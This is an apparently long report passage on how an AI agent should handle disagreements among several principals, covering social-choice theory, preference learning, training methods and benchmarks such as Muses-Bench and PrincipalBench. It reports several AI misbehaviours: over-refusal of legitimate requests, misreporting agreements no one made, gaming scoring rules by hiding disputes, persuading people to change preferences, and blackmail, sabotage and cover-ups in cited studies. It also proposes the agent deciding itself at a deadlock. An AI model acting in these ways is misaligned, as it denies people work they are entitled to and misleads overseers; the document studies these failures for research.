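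This is a case of spurious unanimity, a term coined by the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a poor country with old traditions that is deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people favour the bridge because they want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and favour the bridge because they expect a little more convenience and no great change. Mongin argues that an international organisation with money for the bridge shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to build it, because the people's reasons conflict and their agreement adds nothing to those reasons. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

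"As we all agree" could have been spurious too. Ana and Ben may both have sincerely voted for the trench while expecting it to reveal different things. Ana may have expected rotten drains, which would lead to the complete rebuild she wanted. Ben may have expected sound drains that needed only a little patching, leaving the rest of the money for the roof. When the drains turn out to be rotten, Ben stops supporting the work, even though what he cares about hasn't changed.

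Using a standard model of rational choice, Mongin shows that two people will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Such spurious agreement also leads to an impossibility result. When members of a group differ in both beliefs and tastes, a judge with one consistent set of beliefs and values can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one member's beliefs or tastes. Under a stricter version of the unanimity requirement, no such judge can exist. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this problem by judging Ana's interests by Ana's beliefs and Ben's by Ben's, without ever forming a single view of its own.

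Mongin considers making unanimity binding only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. That avoids the impossibility, but he uses an example of balls drawn from an urn to show that people can share a probability judgement and all be wrong. The same could happen with the courtyard if the co-operative can absorb one unexpected bill but not two, and Ana and Ben have each received one without knowing about the other's. Both think the courtyard is still affordable, because two such bills in a month would be very unlikely. An agent that has seen both bills should show them to everyone, and then Ana and Ben will probably change their minds on their own.

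None of this allows the agent to overrule a decision the officers have made. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and his criticism applies to preferences. If Ana and Ben read the terms of a bet and both accept it, the agent has its instruction, even if a wise friend would advise them against it. But if the agent has only estimated their preferences, matching estimates are not an agreement.

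### Members who exaggerate

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what everyone wants. In practice it has to learn this from people who know that their answers will affect what it does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person whose preferences it has to learn by watching what they do. Both want the same result, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot well. With several principals, the robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each principal wants to maximise their own.

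In the earlier invented courtyard case, signing was worth +10 to Ana, −5 to Ben and +1 to Chen. The total is +6, so an agent that added up their answers would sign. If Ben says −30 instead, the total is −19 and the agent cancels. Ana can anticipate this and say +50. Before long, the agent can learn only who is most willing to exaggerate from their answers.

Fickinger and colleagues describe a real case with some of the same features. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from the messages people sent it on Twitter. In less than a day, a group of pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They were a small part of its audience, but they sent many extreme messages.

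Choosing a cleverer voting system won't remove the problem. A procedure is straightforward if every member has a best way to answer, whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that very few procedures have this property. As Fickinger and colleagues apply the result, a straightforward procedure must belong to one of two types, or be a lottery between procedures of those types:

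- Only two outcomes are possible.
- One member chooses, from a set of options that the others can't influence.

If the officers can only sign or cancel, a majority vote is safe because Ben can never gain by voting for the option he likes less. A helpful agent will tend to add a compromise, and then Ben may do better by voting dishonestly. Suppose he values the roof at 0.6, the compromise at 0.4 and the courtyard at 0. Ana votes for the courtyard, and Chen, who has decided to vote after all, votes for the compromise. If Ben votes honestly for the roof, the three options tie, and a random draw gives him 0.33 on average. If he votes for the compromise, it wins and he gets 0.4.

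Drawing an officer's name from a hat and doing what that officer wants is also straightforward, because nobody gains by lying. But this method always picks one officer's favourite, even when a compromise would be better. If Ana's values are the reverse of Ben's, the compromise is worth 0.8 to the two of them and either one's favourite is worth 0.6.

Fickinger and colleagues get around Gibbard's theorem by giving people a reason not to lie about their preferences. In their "collegial" mechanism, people do some of the work themselves before the robot takes over. The robot learns from what they do, and they keep what they earn, so someone who acts out a false preference gets a worse result from their own work. In the courtyard, the co-operative might give each officer an equal repair budget to spend as they like and let the agent learn from their choices how to spend the rest. If Ben's own project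 matters as much to him as the group's, he gets 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 by being honest and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by pretending to favour the compromise.

This doesn't remove every incentive to lie. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in votes with three people and three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically when voting has no direct consequences. The share falls to a ninth when a voter's own demonstration counts as much as the robot's action. Strategic behaviour disappears completely only if people care much more about their own work than about the robot's. If payoffs are whole numbers up to *M*, it is enough for each person to care more than *M* times as much about their own work. When payoffs can be any number, a person who is nearly indifferent between two options may need a far larger stake in their own work.

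The drawback is that people have to obtain a large part of the benefit without the agent's help, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. An earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), adds that while individuals are in control, the system serves each of them in turn rather than the group. By watching people, the agent also learns only which options they like best. Neither Ana nor Ben would spend their own budget on the compromise, so the agent might never discover that the compromise has the highest total.

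Fickinger and colleagues partly solve this by rewarding each person only for choices they haven't made before, so that they gradually reveal their whole ranking. Even then, they only limit how far the result can fall short of the best total, and the limit loosens as the number of options grows. They tested strategic behavior in a small simulated grid, not with real committees. A group with an order due on Friday also wouldn't have time for a month of trial budgets.

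### Four rules for settling the dispute

The agent is therefore unlikely to get honest, comparable utilities for all three officers. Simpler rules need less information:

| Rule | What it would mean for the courtyard |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whoever wins Chen's vote gets their way |
| A veto for each member | The agent can't sign over Ben's objection, so the order lapses |
| Splitting the task | Ana and Ben each direct part of the budget |
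| Acting only where wishes cohere | The agent fences the trench and leaves the order undecided |

Majority rule works best with two options and an odd number of voters. Everyone has the same influence, nobody gains by voting dishonestly, and there is always a decision if everyone votes. Nobody has to compare Ana's pleasure with Ben's worry, but this also means that two people who hardly care can outvote one who cares a lot. The same people may also lose on every project. If Ana and Chen always agree, Ben is helping to pay for an agent that never does what he wants when he disagrees with them.

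With three options, there may be no majority winner. Suppose Ana ranks the courtyard first, then the compromise, then the roof. Ben ranks the roof first, then the courtyard, then the compromise. Chen ranks the compromise first, then the roof, then the courtyard. In votes between pairs, the courtyard beats the compromise, the compromise beats the roof, and the roof beats the courtyard, each time by two votes to one. If the agent holds a vote on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, it can make any option win by choosing which pair goes first.

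A veto protects people from the worst thing a majority could do to them. Critch points out that people will share a machine only if each expects to do at least as well as they would without a deal, and a veto comes close to guaranteeing this. It makes most sense for actions that would do one member serious and permanent harm, such as selling Ben's flat. But it favours whoever likes what happens when nothing is approved, as Ben does here. Ben could also demand a new bathroom in return for his vote, and if Ana paid for it, everyone would learn to object first and bargain later. For ordinary purchases, the earlier calculation with three overseers showed that honest mistakes alone can make a veto worse than asking nobody.

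Splitting the task avoids many of the problems with weights. If Ana directs the courtyard money and Ben directs the roof money, the agent doesn't have to compare their utilities or decide who is right about the roof. Each of them acts on their own beliefs and bears more of the consequences. Splitting is probably the best rule when the work divides cleanly and people care about different parts of it.

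Building projects often can't be divided. Suppose the co-operative has £20,000, the courtyard costs £15,000 and the roof costs £18,000. Giving Ana and Ben £10,000 each pays for neither project. They could take turns, with the roof this year and the courtyard next, but only if one project can wait and the person who goes first can't back out later. Splitting can also replace one agent that serves two people with two agents that work against each other. Critch's paper begins with this worry. If sharing an agent is unattractive, a couple may end up with household robots that work against each other, and rival nations may race to build separate military AI systems, with less time to make them safe.

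The fourth rule comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a much more ambitious proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of all humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree, and would leave options open and wait where humanity's future choices are unpredictable.

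Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", so making something specific happen would take more agreement than preventing it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI of this kind would leave the problem pending rather than guess, and would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

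Without the superintelligence, this sensibly describes what an agent can do during a quarrel. Ana, Ben and Chen all want the trench made safe and the bills paid, so the agent can fence the trench and pay the bills. Ana and Ben may both want the roof surveyed, even though she expects the survey to clear it and he expects the survey to condemn it. Mongin would call that agreement spurious, but the agent has a better reason to order the survey, which is that all three officers need to know the roof's condition.

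Extrapolation is the dangerous part, because an agent allowed to act on what Ben would want if he knew more can ignore what he is telling it, and he has no way to prove it wrong. Yudkowsky was wary of this too, and thought a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By that standard, the agent may assume that Ben would want to know about a mistake in the supplier's invoice, but not that a wiser Ben would prefer the courtyard.

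The rule also fails where the officers most need help, because there may be no coherent wish about the order, even after extrapolation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems the great difficulty of building it and the possibility that human values don't converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal's text obsolete almost immediately after publication. Because nobody is holding the slot, waiting for coherence also favours Ben.

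These rules work better together because they fail in different cases. The agent can start with whatever all three officers want, then divide whatever divides cleanly, and put the remaining questions to a vote. A veto is worth keeping for decisions that would seriously and permanently harm one member. For the courtyard, this leaves only the question of whether to sign. A majority vote between two options is hard to manipulate, but it will be tied if Chen still abstains.

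At that point Ana and Ben might agree to toss a coin. A coin toss doesn't account for the difference between losing 8 and losing 10, but it gives them equal chances, neither of them can manipulate it, and the agent doesn't have to judge between them. If they refuse that as well, no formula can make the agent's choice theirs. The agent should take whichever course it expects to harm the co-operative least, and tell all three officers that the decision was its own.

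## Training agents for broken agreements

An agent will probably hold the order, write to all three officers and admit which decisions were its own only if developers train it to. Ordinary training gives it little practice. Models learn mostly from conversations with one user, and developers then reward them with a single score for how much people like their answers. Both steps make it harder for the agent to distinguish what Ana wants from what Ben wants.

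### Conversations with only one user

A chat model first learns by imitating example conversations. Each message has a role, usually system (for standing instructions), user or assistant. Some companies add a developer role, but Yang and colleagues point out that this still doesn't separate one user from another. They compare three message formats:

| Format | How Ana's and Ben's messages reach the model |
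|---|---|
| Single-user | Both arrive as messages from "the user" |
| Multi-user, serialized | One user message contains both, each labelled with a name |
| Multi-user, native | Ana and Ben each have a role of their own |

They used the serialized format because the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users. They tried labelling each speaker with the word "says", a colon, or XML tags, but the choice made little difference to how well models controlled access to private information.

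A capable model can read the speaker labels, but they are ordinary text, so Ben could type a line that begins "Ana:" and nothing in the format would show that he wrote it. Also, a user who contradicts an earlier message in single-user data has nearly always changed their mind, so a model trained on it probably gets a lot of practice at the recency rule (follow the latest instruction) and very little at noticing that two people disagree.

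### One reward for people who disagree

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula gives each answer a score *u* and assumes that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with this probability:

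$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The formula leaves out who is rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. The date can also be hidden context, and without it, Ben's ratings from March and June would look like those of one inconsistent person.

They prove that, with unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters think like Ana and 40% like Ben, and they value each choice at 10 minus its loss in the invented courtyard figures:

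| Choice | Value to raters like Ana | Value to raters like Ben | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Hold | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 50% |
| Cancel | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 40% |

An agent trained on these comparisons would sign, although holding has the highest average value and is nobody's worst choice. The comparisons record that raters such as Ana prefer signing to holding, but not how slight that preference is.

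In a higher-stakes example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the raters who think like Ben pretend that holding is their first choice, holding wins 70% of its comparisons and beats signing. Those raters then get an outcome they value at 8 instead of 0. In this case the lie also produces the best average result, but lying generally makes the data less reliable.

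Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method had detected the hidden disagreement.

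They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the low end of its range.

In the courtyard case, signing should have a wide range of scores and holding a narrow one, so a cautious agent would hold. But if raters split evenly between Ana and Ben, all three comparisons are ties, and the method can't identify which choices divide people. It would need more comparisons, for example with a more expensive hold that everyone likes less.

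Common practice seems to have changed little since 2023. Yang and colleagues still describe RLHF as typically reducing preferences to one reward, and they leave how to weigh different users' preferences to future work. Developers can instead model each person's preferences separately, as Bakker and colleagues did with a mediation system that predicted each member's agreement with a draft. Such a system can learn that Ana and Ben want different things, but its designers still have to decide what it should do about that.

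### Making a question worth asking

Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and "I've signed the order" looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

1. The model drafts a reply.
2. A second model plays the user, who has a hidden goal, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
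3. The system scores the resulting conversation. It repeats the simulation and averages the scores to get the reply's reward.
4. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a whole conversation is:

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length}, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ controls how much it matters. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Asking a question can now earn a higher reward than answering immediately, if the user's reply improves the final result enough to outweigh the extra text.

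Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to edit documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. On average, it performed the tasks 18.5% better than the best baseline, and its interactivity was 46.3% better. The interactivity figure is weaker evidence because training had directly rewarded interactivity. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the method increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions helped less and sometimes led it to ask needless ones.

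Later work has made the rewards more specific. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both the timing and content of its questions, and reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's, with shorter conversations. But according to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the remaining bottleneck is what models do after they receive a clarification.

Agents also need to cope with partial answers. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences of a simulated user's replies from the agent, without the user knowing. An agent trained with complete replies succeeded on 53.9% of a set of retail tasks when it saw every reply in full, but on only 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being hidden. An agent trained with incomplete replies did no better, succeeding on 39.2% under the same conditions.

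On a set of booking tasks, a prompt made agents ask questions five times as often after a gap but changed their success rate by less than two points. Asking one question at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap. The standard training method contributes to the problem by giving every turn in a conversation the same credit, whether it is a useful question or a pointless repeated search.

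Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Training could then compare different actions taken in the same situation. On the booking tasks with incomplete replies, this method raised the success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% for a smaller model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a larger one. The gains are promising but not conclusive, because three runs of a single setup differed by up to 6.1 points.

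For a group, the written state could include who has answered, who has the authority to decide, and which facts each member has seen. That would make it easier during training to distinguish an agent that asked Chen for a deciding vote from one that asked Ana to repeat herself.

### Practice groups that fall out

An agent could practise on simulated committees whose members change their minds during a task. Existing simulators mostly play one person at a time, but some already simulate a person whose mind changes. *TRACER* (2026) trains a simulated user to produce a reason, a score for its current intent and a reply at every turn. The simulated user first learns from real conversations, and training then rewards it for following a path similar to the real person's.

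To extend this to the courtyard, a designer could take these steps:

1. Give each simulated officer private aims and beliefs, and give the group a voting rule.
2. Let the agreement hold in some runs. In others, make it false from the start, or break it with a change of mind, a new fact or a new officer.
3. Let the news reach the officers at different times, and let some of their messages be vague or get lost.
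4. Record what each officer wants after every message, so that the scorer knows whether the agreement still holds.

It would be best to change only one thing between simulations. Bao and colleagues hid parts of the user's replies instead of prompting for a vaguer user, because a new prompt could also have changed what the user knew and wanted. Similarly, two simulated committees could be identical except that a surveyor's report reaches Ben in only one of them. If an agent pauses in both, it has not learned to notice when an agreement breaks.

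The simulated officers also have to be difficult in realistic ways. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that models trained as assistants simulate users poorly because they are too cooperative and organised. A Ben built this way would state his objection clearly on Monday and accept the first sensible compromise. Yang and colleagues found that success at arranging meetings depended on which model played the users, so an agent could score well partly because its simulated committee was easy to work with.

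The share of practice runs in which the agreement breaks also matters. An agent that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn to sign if nearly all of them kept agreeing, or to cancel if nearly all of them stopped. It would then apply that habit to real officers, who might be very different.

### A role for each person

Yang and colleagues didn't test the native format, so its benefits remain speculative. The product, rather than the person typing, would attach an identity to each message, which would stop Ben from posing as Ana by typing her name, though he could still log in with her password.

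Adding the roles wouldn't be enough, because a model has to learn what they mean. Developers already train models to give privileged messages priority over less trusted ones, but that teaches a ranking. For the officers, the roles have to distinguish Ben from Ana without implying that either is senior. If the first person named in each training example was usually the boss, the model could learn to obey whoever came first. Developers could prevent this by shuffling the names and their order.

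Yang and colleagues also argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect and contest, because a fixed ranking by seniority could entrench existing inequalities. Ordinary software can enforce part of such a policy. For example, it could block the supplier's order until two officers have confirmed it, no matter how the model interprets their messages. This would limit the damage if the agent misunderstood, though it wouldn't teach the agent to explain the dispute fairly.

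### Teaching reasons or cases

Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of disputes in which one member says "go on", another says "stop" and the agent pays for a week's delay. The agent may learn to keep options open, or only to pay for a delay whenever two people disagree. The difference would become obvious once a supplier refused to wait.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with more serious misconduct. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's older models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve their goals. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced the average misconduct rate from 22% to 15%.

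The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The actions in the new answers were still correct, but they were better explained. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a much larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

A less obvious dataset worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In it, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the assistant had no temptation of its own to resist. This dataset also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test mostly improved scores on that test. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal, since misconduct rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

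In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training for broken agreements could use the same approach. For example, the secretary of an allotment society might ask what to do when one trustee orders the demolition of a shed and another forbids it. A good answer would explain that a secretary can't settle the trustees' dispute, that demolition is hard to reverse, and that leaving the shed alone also favours one side. An agent that had learned those reasons might apply them to a dispute over a courtyard, even if it had never practised on one.

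This is a reasonable hope, but unlike blackmail, which is clearly wrong, signing the order may turn out to be right. An agent that is good at giving reasons could find good reasons to take Ana's side. So the training examples would need to include cases where the agent has a convincing argument for one side and still leaves the decision to the group.

Good test results may also not carry over to real work. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and don't present their methods as a substitute for good rewards in reinforcement learning. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

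Deleting every example of an agent obeying the last speaker may not remove the habit either, judging by analogy with a result in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026). The paper examines unwanted traits that a model had picked up from another model's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts altogether did not.

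In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on separate tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each of those problems already had public benchmarks, so a good test of how agents act in group disputes might make it much easier to train them to handle such disputes.

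### What to reward when no answer is right

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a run has a correct result, such as code that works. In a dispute, the officers may never settle, and if they do, the result depends partly on luck. With a 69% chance that the group continues, an agent that signs without asking anyone will look right about seven times in ten.

It therefore makes sense to score the agent's conduct as well. An ordinary preference model may be a poor judge of it. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with a preference model than with a judge that only checked whether the assistant had resisted temptation.

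The following scoring rule is our own sketch, with invented and untested weights. The agent starts at zero and loses points:

| What the rule checks | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Money | 1 for each £1,000 lost compared with the best choice in hindsight, including holding fees |
| Officers' time | 0.1 for each officer who receives a question, each time |
| Notice | 3 for each officer who didn't receive, before the order was signed or lapsed, both requests, the costs and what would happen by default |
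| Honesty | 5 for reporting a group decision that the group hasn't made |

Suppose the officers have an 80% chance of answering within a week. A careful agent writes to all three once, holds the order, and signs if nobody answers. On average it loses 2.9 points: 0.3 for the questions, 2 for the hold, and 0.6 for the chance of signing wrongly when nobody answers.

An agent that signs at once and tells nobody loses 3.1 points on money, hardly more than an agent that behaves well. The notice penalty raises its total loss to 12.1, and falsely reporting that it signed "as you all agreed" raises the loss to 17.1. Nearly all the incentive to behave well comes from the checks on notice and honesty, so an agent that can fool those checks has the most to gain.

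**Asking endlessly.** A developer who worries that agents ask too little might add a bonus of 0.5 for each relevant question. Asking all three officers a question subtracts only 0.3, so the agent would gain 0.2 each time and score highest by never stopping. A time limit can also reward delay. If a practice run ends before the officers decide, and the scorer records no loss on the order, an agent that asks one vague question and holds for a week loses only 2.3 and scores better than the careful agent.

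The scorer can fix this by treating the order as lapsed and working out what the group would have decided, which raises the expected loss to 7.8. Limiting questions may also help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with different interaction budgets and tests them with people, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on the user.

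**Siding with the last speaker.** If the scorer treats the latest message as the group's decision, the agent can question Ben on Monday and Ana on Friday morning, then do whatever Ana wants and appear to have lost nothing on the order. To prevent this, the scorer should apply the group's voting rule to all the officers' positions, regardless of when they wrote.

**Hiding the dispute.** If the scorer reads only the agent's final report, an agent can reduce its loss from 17.1 to 3.1 by leaving out Ben's objection. The scorer has to check what each officer received. It also has to penalise an agent that avoids opening Ben's message, or the agent can escape blame by not knowing about his objection.

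These repairs rely on a record of what the officers want, which a simulator can supply but a real committee can't. Rewards for conduct may also fail to teach anything. In early experiments, Bao and colleagues rewarded agents for filling gaps in what they knew, but the agents did so too rarely for the reward to change their behaviour. Rewarding an accurate written state made training results worse, because accuracy had little connection with success.

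### When persuasion pays

A more serious flaw in the money check is that an agent can do well by changing what the group decides, as well as by predicting it. If the agent signs the order on Monday and spends the week convincing Ben that the roof is fine, the group may decide to continue, and the order will appear to have cost nothing.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain how training can encourage an agent to change what a person wants, even if nobody intends it to. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system will interact with Bob more than twice, it gets the highest total rating by continuing to show him conspiracy theories, although Bob would never have wanted this at the start.

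Rewarding an agent for the whole conversation gives it a reason to ask questions, but can also give it more time to earn reward by changing someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence people when the reward follows their current preferences. Shortening the horizon isn't a complete solution, because it can create other incentives for influence and would remove much of the reason to ask.

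Scoring everything by what the officers wanted at the start doesn't work either, because it leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If the system had learned Bob's preferences after he came to believe conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him permanently. In the courtyard, an agent rewarded for satisfying the officers' original wishes would have no reason to send them a survey that might change their minds.

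Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining success when preferences can change. Each either allows influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Doing nothing isn't neutral in the courtyard, so the cautious definitions don't help there.

In a simulation, unlike in real life, a designer could run each dispute twice, once with the agent and once with a plain messenger that sends every officer all the facts the agent has. If 69% of the groups with the messenger continue, and 90% of the groups with the agent do, the agent has raised that share by 21 percentage points beyond the effect of the facts. That difference deserves investigation but not an automatic penalty, because the agent may have found a compromise that nobody else had thought of.

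The comparison is only as good as the simulated officers. If they give in to the first confident argument, the agent will learn from practice that persuasion is an easy way to end a dispute, and it may then try to persuade the real Ben.

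## Testing agents on broken agreements

An agent that keeps pressing Ben until he gives in would get full marks on a test that counts only settled disputes. Testers have to look at what the agent does between Ben's objection and Friday's deadline to find out whether it is fit to work for the officers. Published benchmarks cover parts of this. The broadest is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues have run on 26 models.

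### Several users and a known right answer

The formal model behind Muses-Bench treats serving several users as a constrained choice:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here *a* is the agent's action, *U<sub>i</sub>* is how well it serves user *i*, given that user's authority and private information, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the user's weight. 𝓕 is the set of actions that an explicit policy allows. Under that policy, the agent can't give a junior user something incompatible with what a senior user wants, and it can't show private information to anyone who lacks permission.

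This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with extra limits, so somebody still has to choose the weights. Yang and colleagues chose them in advance for three scenarios, which gives every episode a right answer:

| Scenario | The agent's job | Whose wishes count | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Choose which of several users' requests to accept, and carry them out | Higher authority wins a conflict | F1 for the choice of requests; share of checkable requirements met, such as a word limit |
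| Controlling access | Give a restricted document to some users and refuse others, who may lie about their authority | A list names the authorised users | Privacy (unauthorised users who learn nothing); utility (authorised users who get what they need) |
| Arranging a meeting | Find a time that suits everyone who must attend | Everyone counts equally | Share of meetings with a valid time |

The first scenario has 1,298 episodes for carrying out instructions and 304 for choosing between them. The other two have 216 each. These are the results for four of the strongest models:

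| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

Individual models behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to the wrong person, but it failed about four in ten people who were entitled to an answer. In the courtyard, an agent like this would keep Ben's confidences but might also refuse to show Chen the supplier's terms.

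Nearly every model became less accurate at carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score also fell over long conversations, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a test with only one question would have missed most of its leaks.

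The presence of other people also changed how models behaved, in ways that would be hard to predict from a test with one user. When Yang and colleagues left GPT-5.2 alone with an unauthorised user, it leaked information in 32% of episodes, but it never did so when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when others were present. Its privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation, compared with 7 points when it was alone with the attacker.

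The meeting scenario is the closest to the courtyard, and it was the hardest for most models. In a control experiment with four older models, Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with one organiser who answered from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15–32 points even though the scheduling constraints were the same, so most of the difficulty was in keeping track of separate people.

In one transcript, Llama-3-70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert answered that he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical maintenance, and Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. The model announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30, assured Rupert that the time worked for him and closed the conversation. Since both Rupert and Oliver had offered 11:00, it should have asked the other four whether they could meet then. Newer models make this mistake less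 often, but even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange a valid meeting one time in five.

Written rules didn't reliably improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of the users and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed by no more than the margin of error for the other two. A co-operative should still put a voting rule in its mandate, but it can't assume the agent will apply the rule correctly.

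Muses-Bench leaves out most of what makes the courtyard case difficult. Its rules always determine the right answer, whereas Ana and Ben have equal rank and may have no rule to follow. Its conflict task takes a single turn, so the model receives all the requests at once and never has to deal with half-finished work. People in the meeting scenario reveal constraints gradually, but nobody who supported a plan turns against it after the agent has begun to carry it out. The 26 models tested also don't include the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

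### One principal and an outsider

PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi present in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tests whether an agent stays loyal to one person while it talks to someone else. It has 75 items in six groups, which the paper calls cells. Five of them cover ways to let the principal down, and the sixth catches agents that refuse everything:

| Cell | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells a buyer that the seller would take $12,000 for a car |
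| Capitulation | It accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | It mentions that the seller is keen to get the sale done |
| Authoring | It writes the seller's minimum price into an advertisement |
| Moderation | It lets a manager work out who reported a colleague |
| Sanity | It refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for the seller |

A program searches each conversation for the withheld facts, and two language models judge whether the agent did harm, which includes refusing a legitimate request. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items, each with three different system prompts. Nine models did harm in at most 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 did harm in 46.0%, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The three worst models leaked withheld facts in only 3% of runs but refused a legitimate request in 67%.

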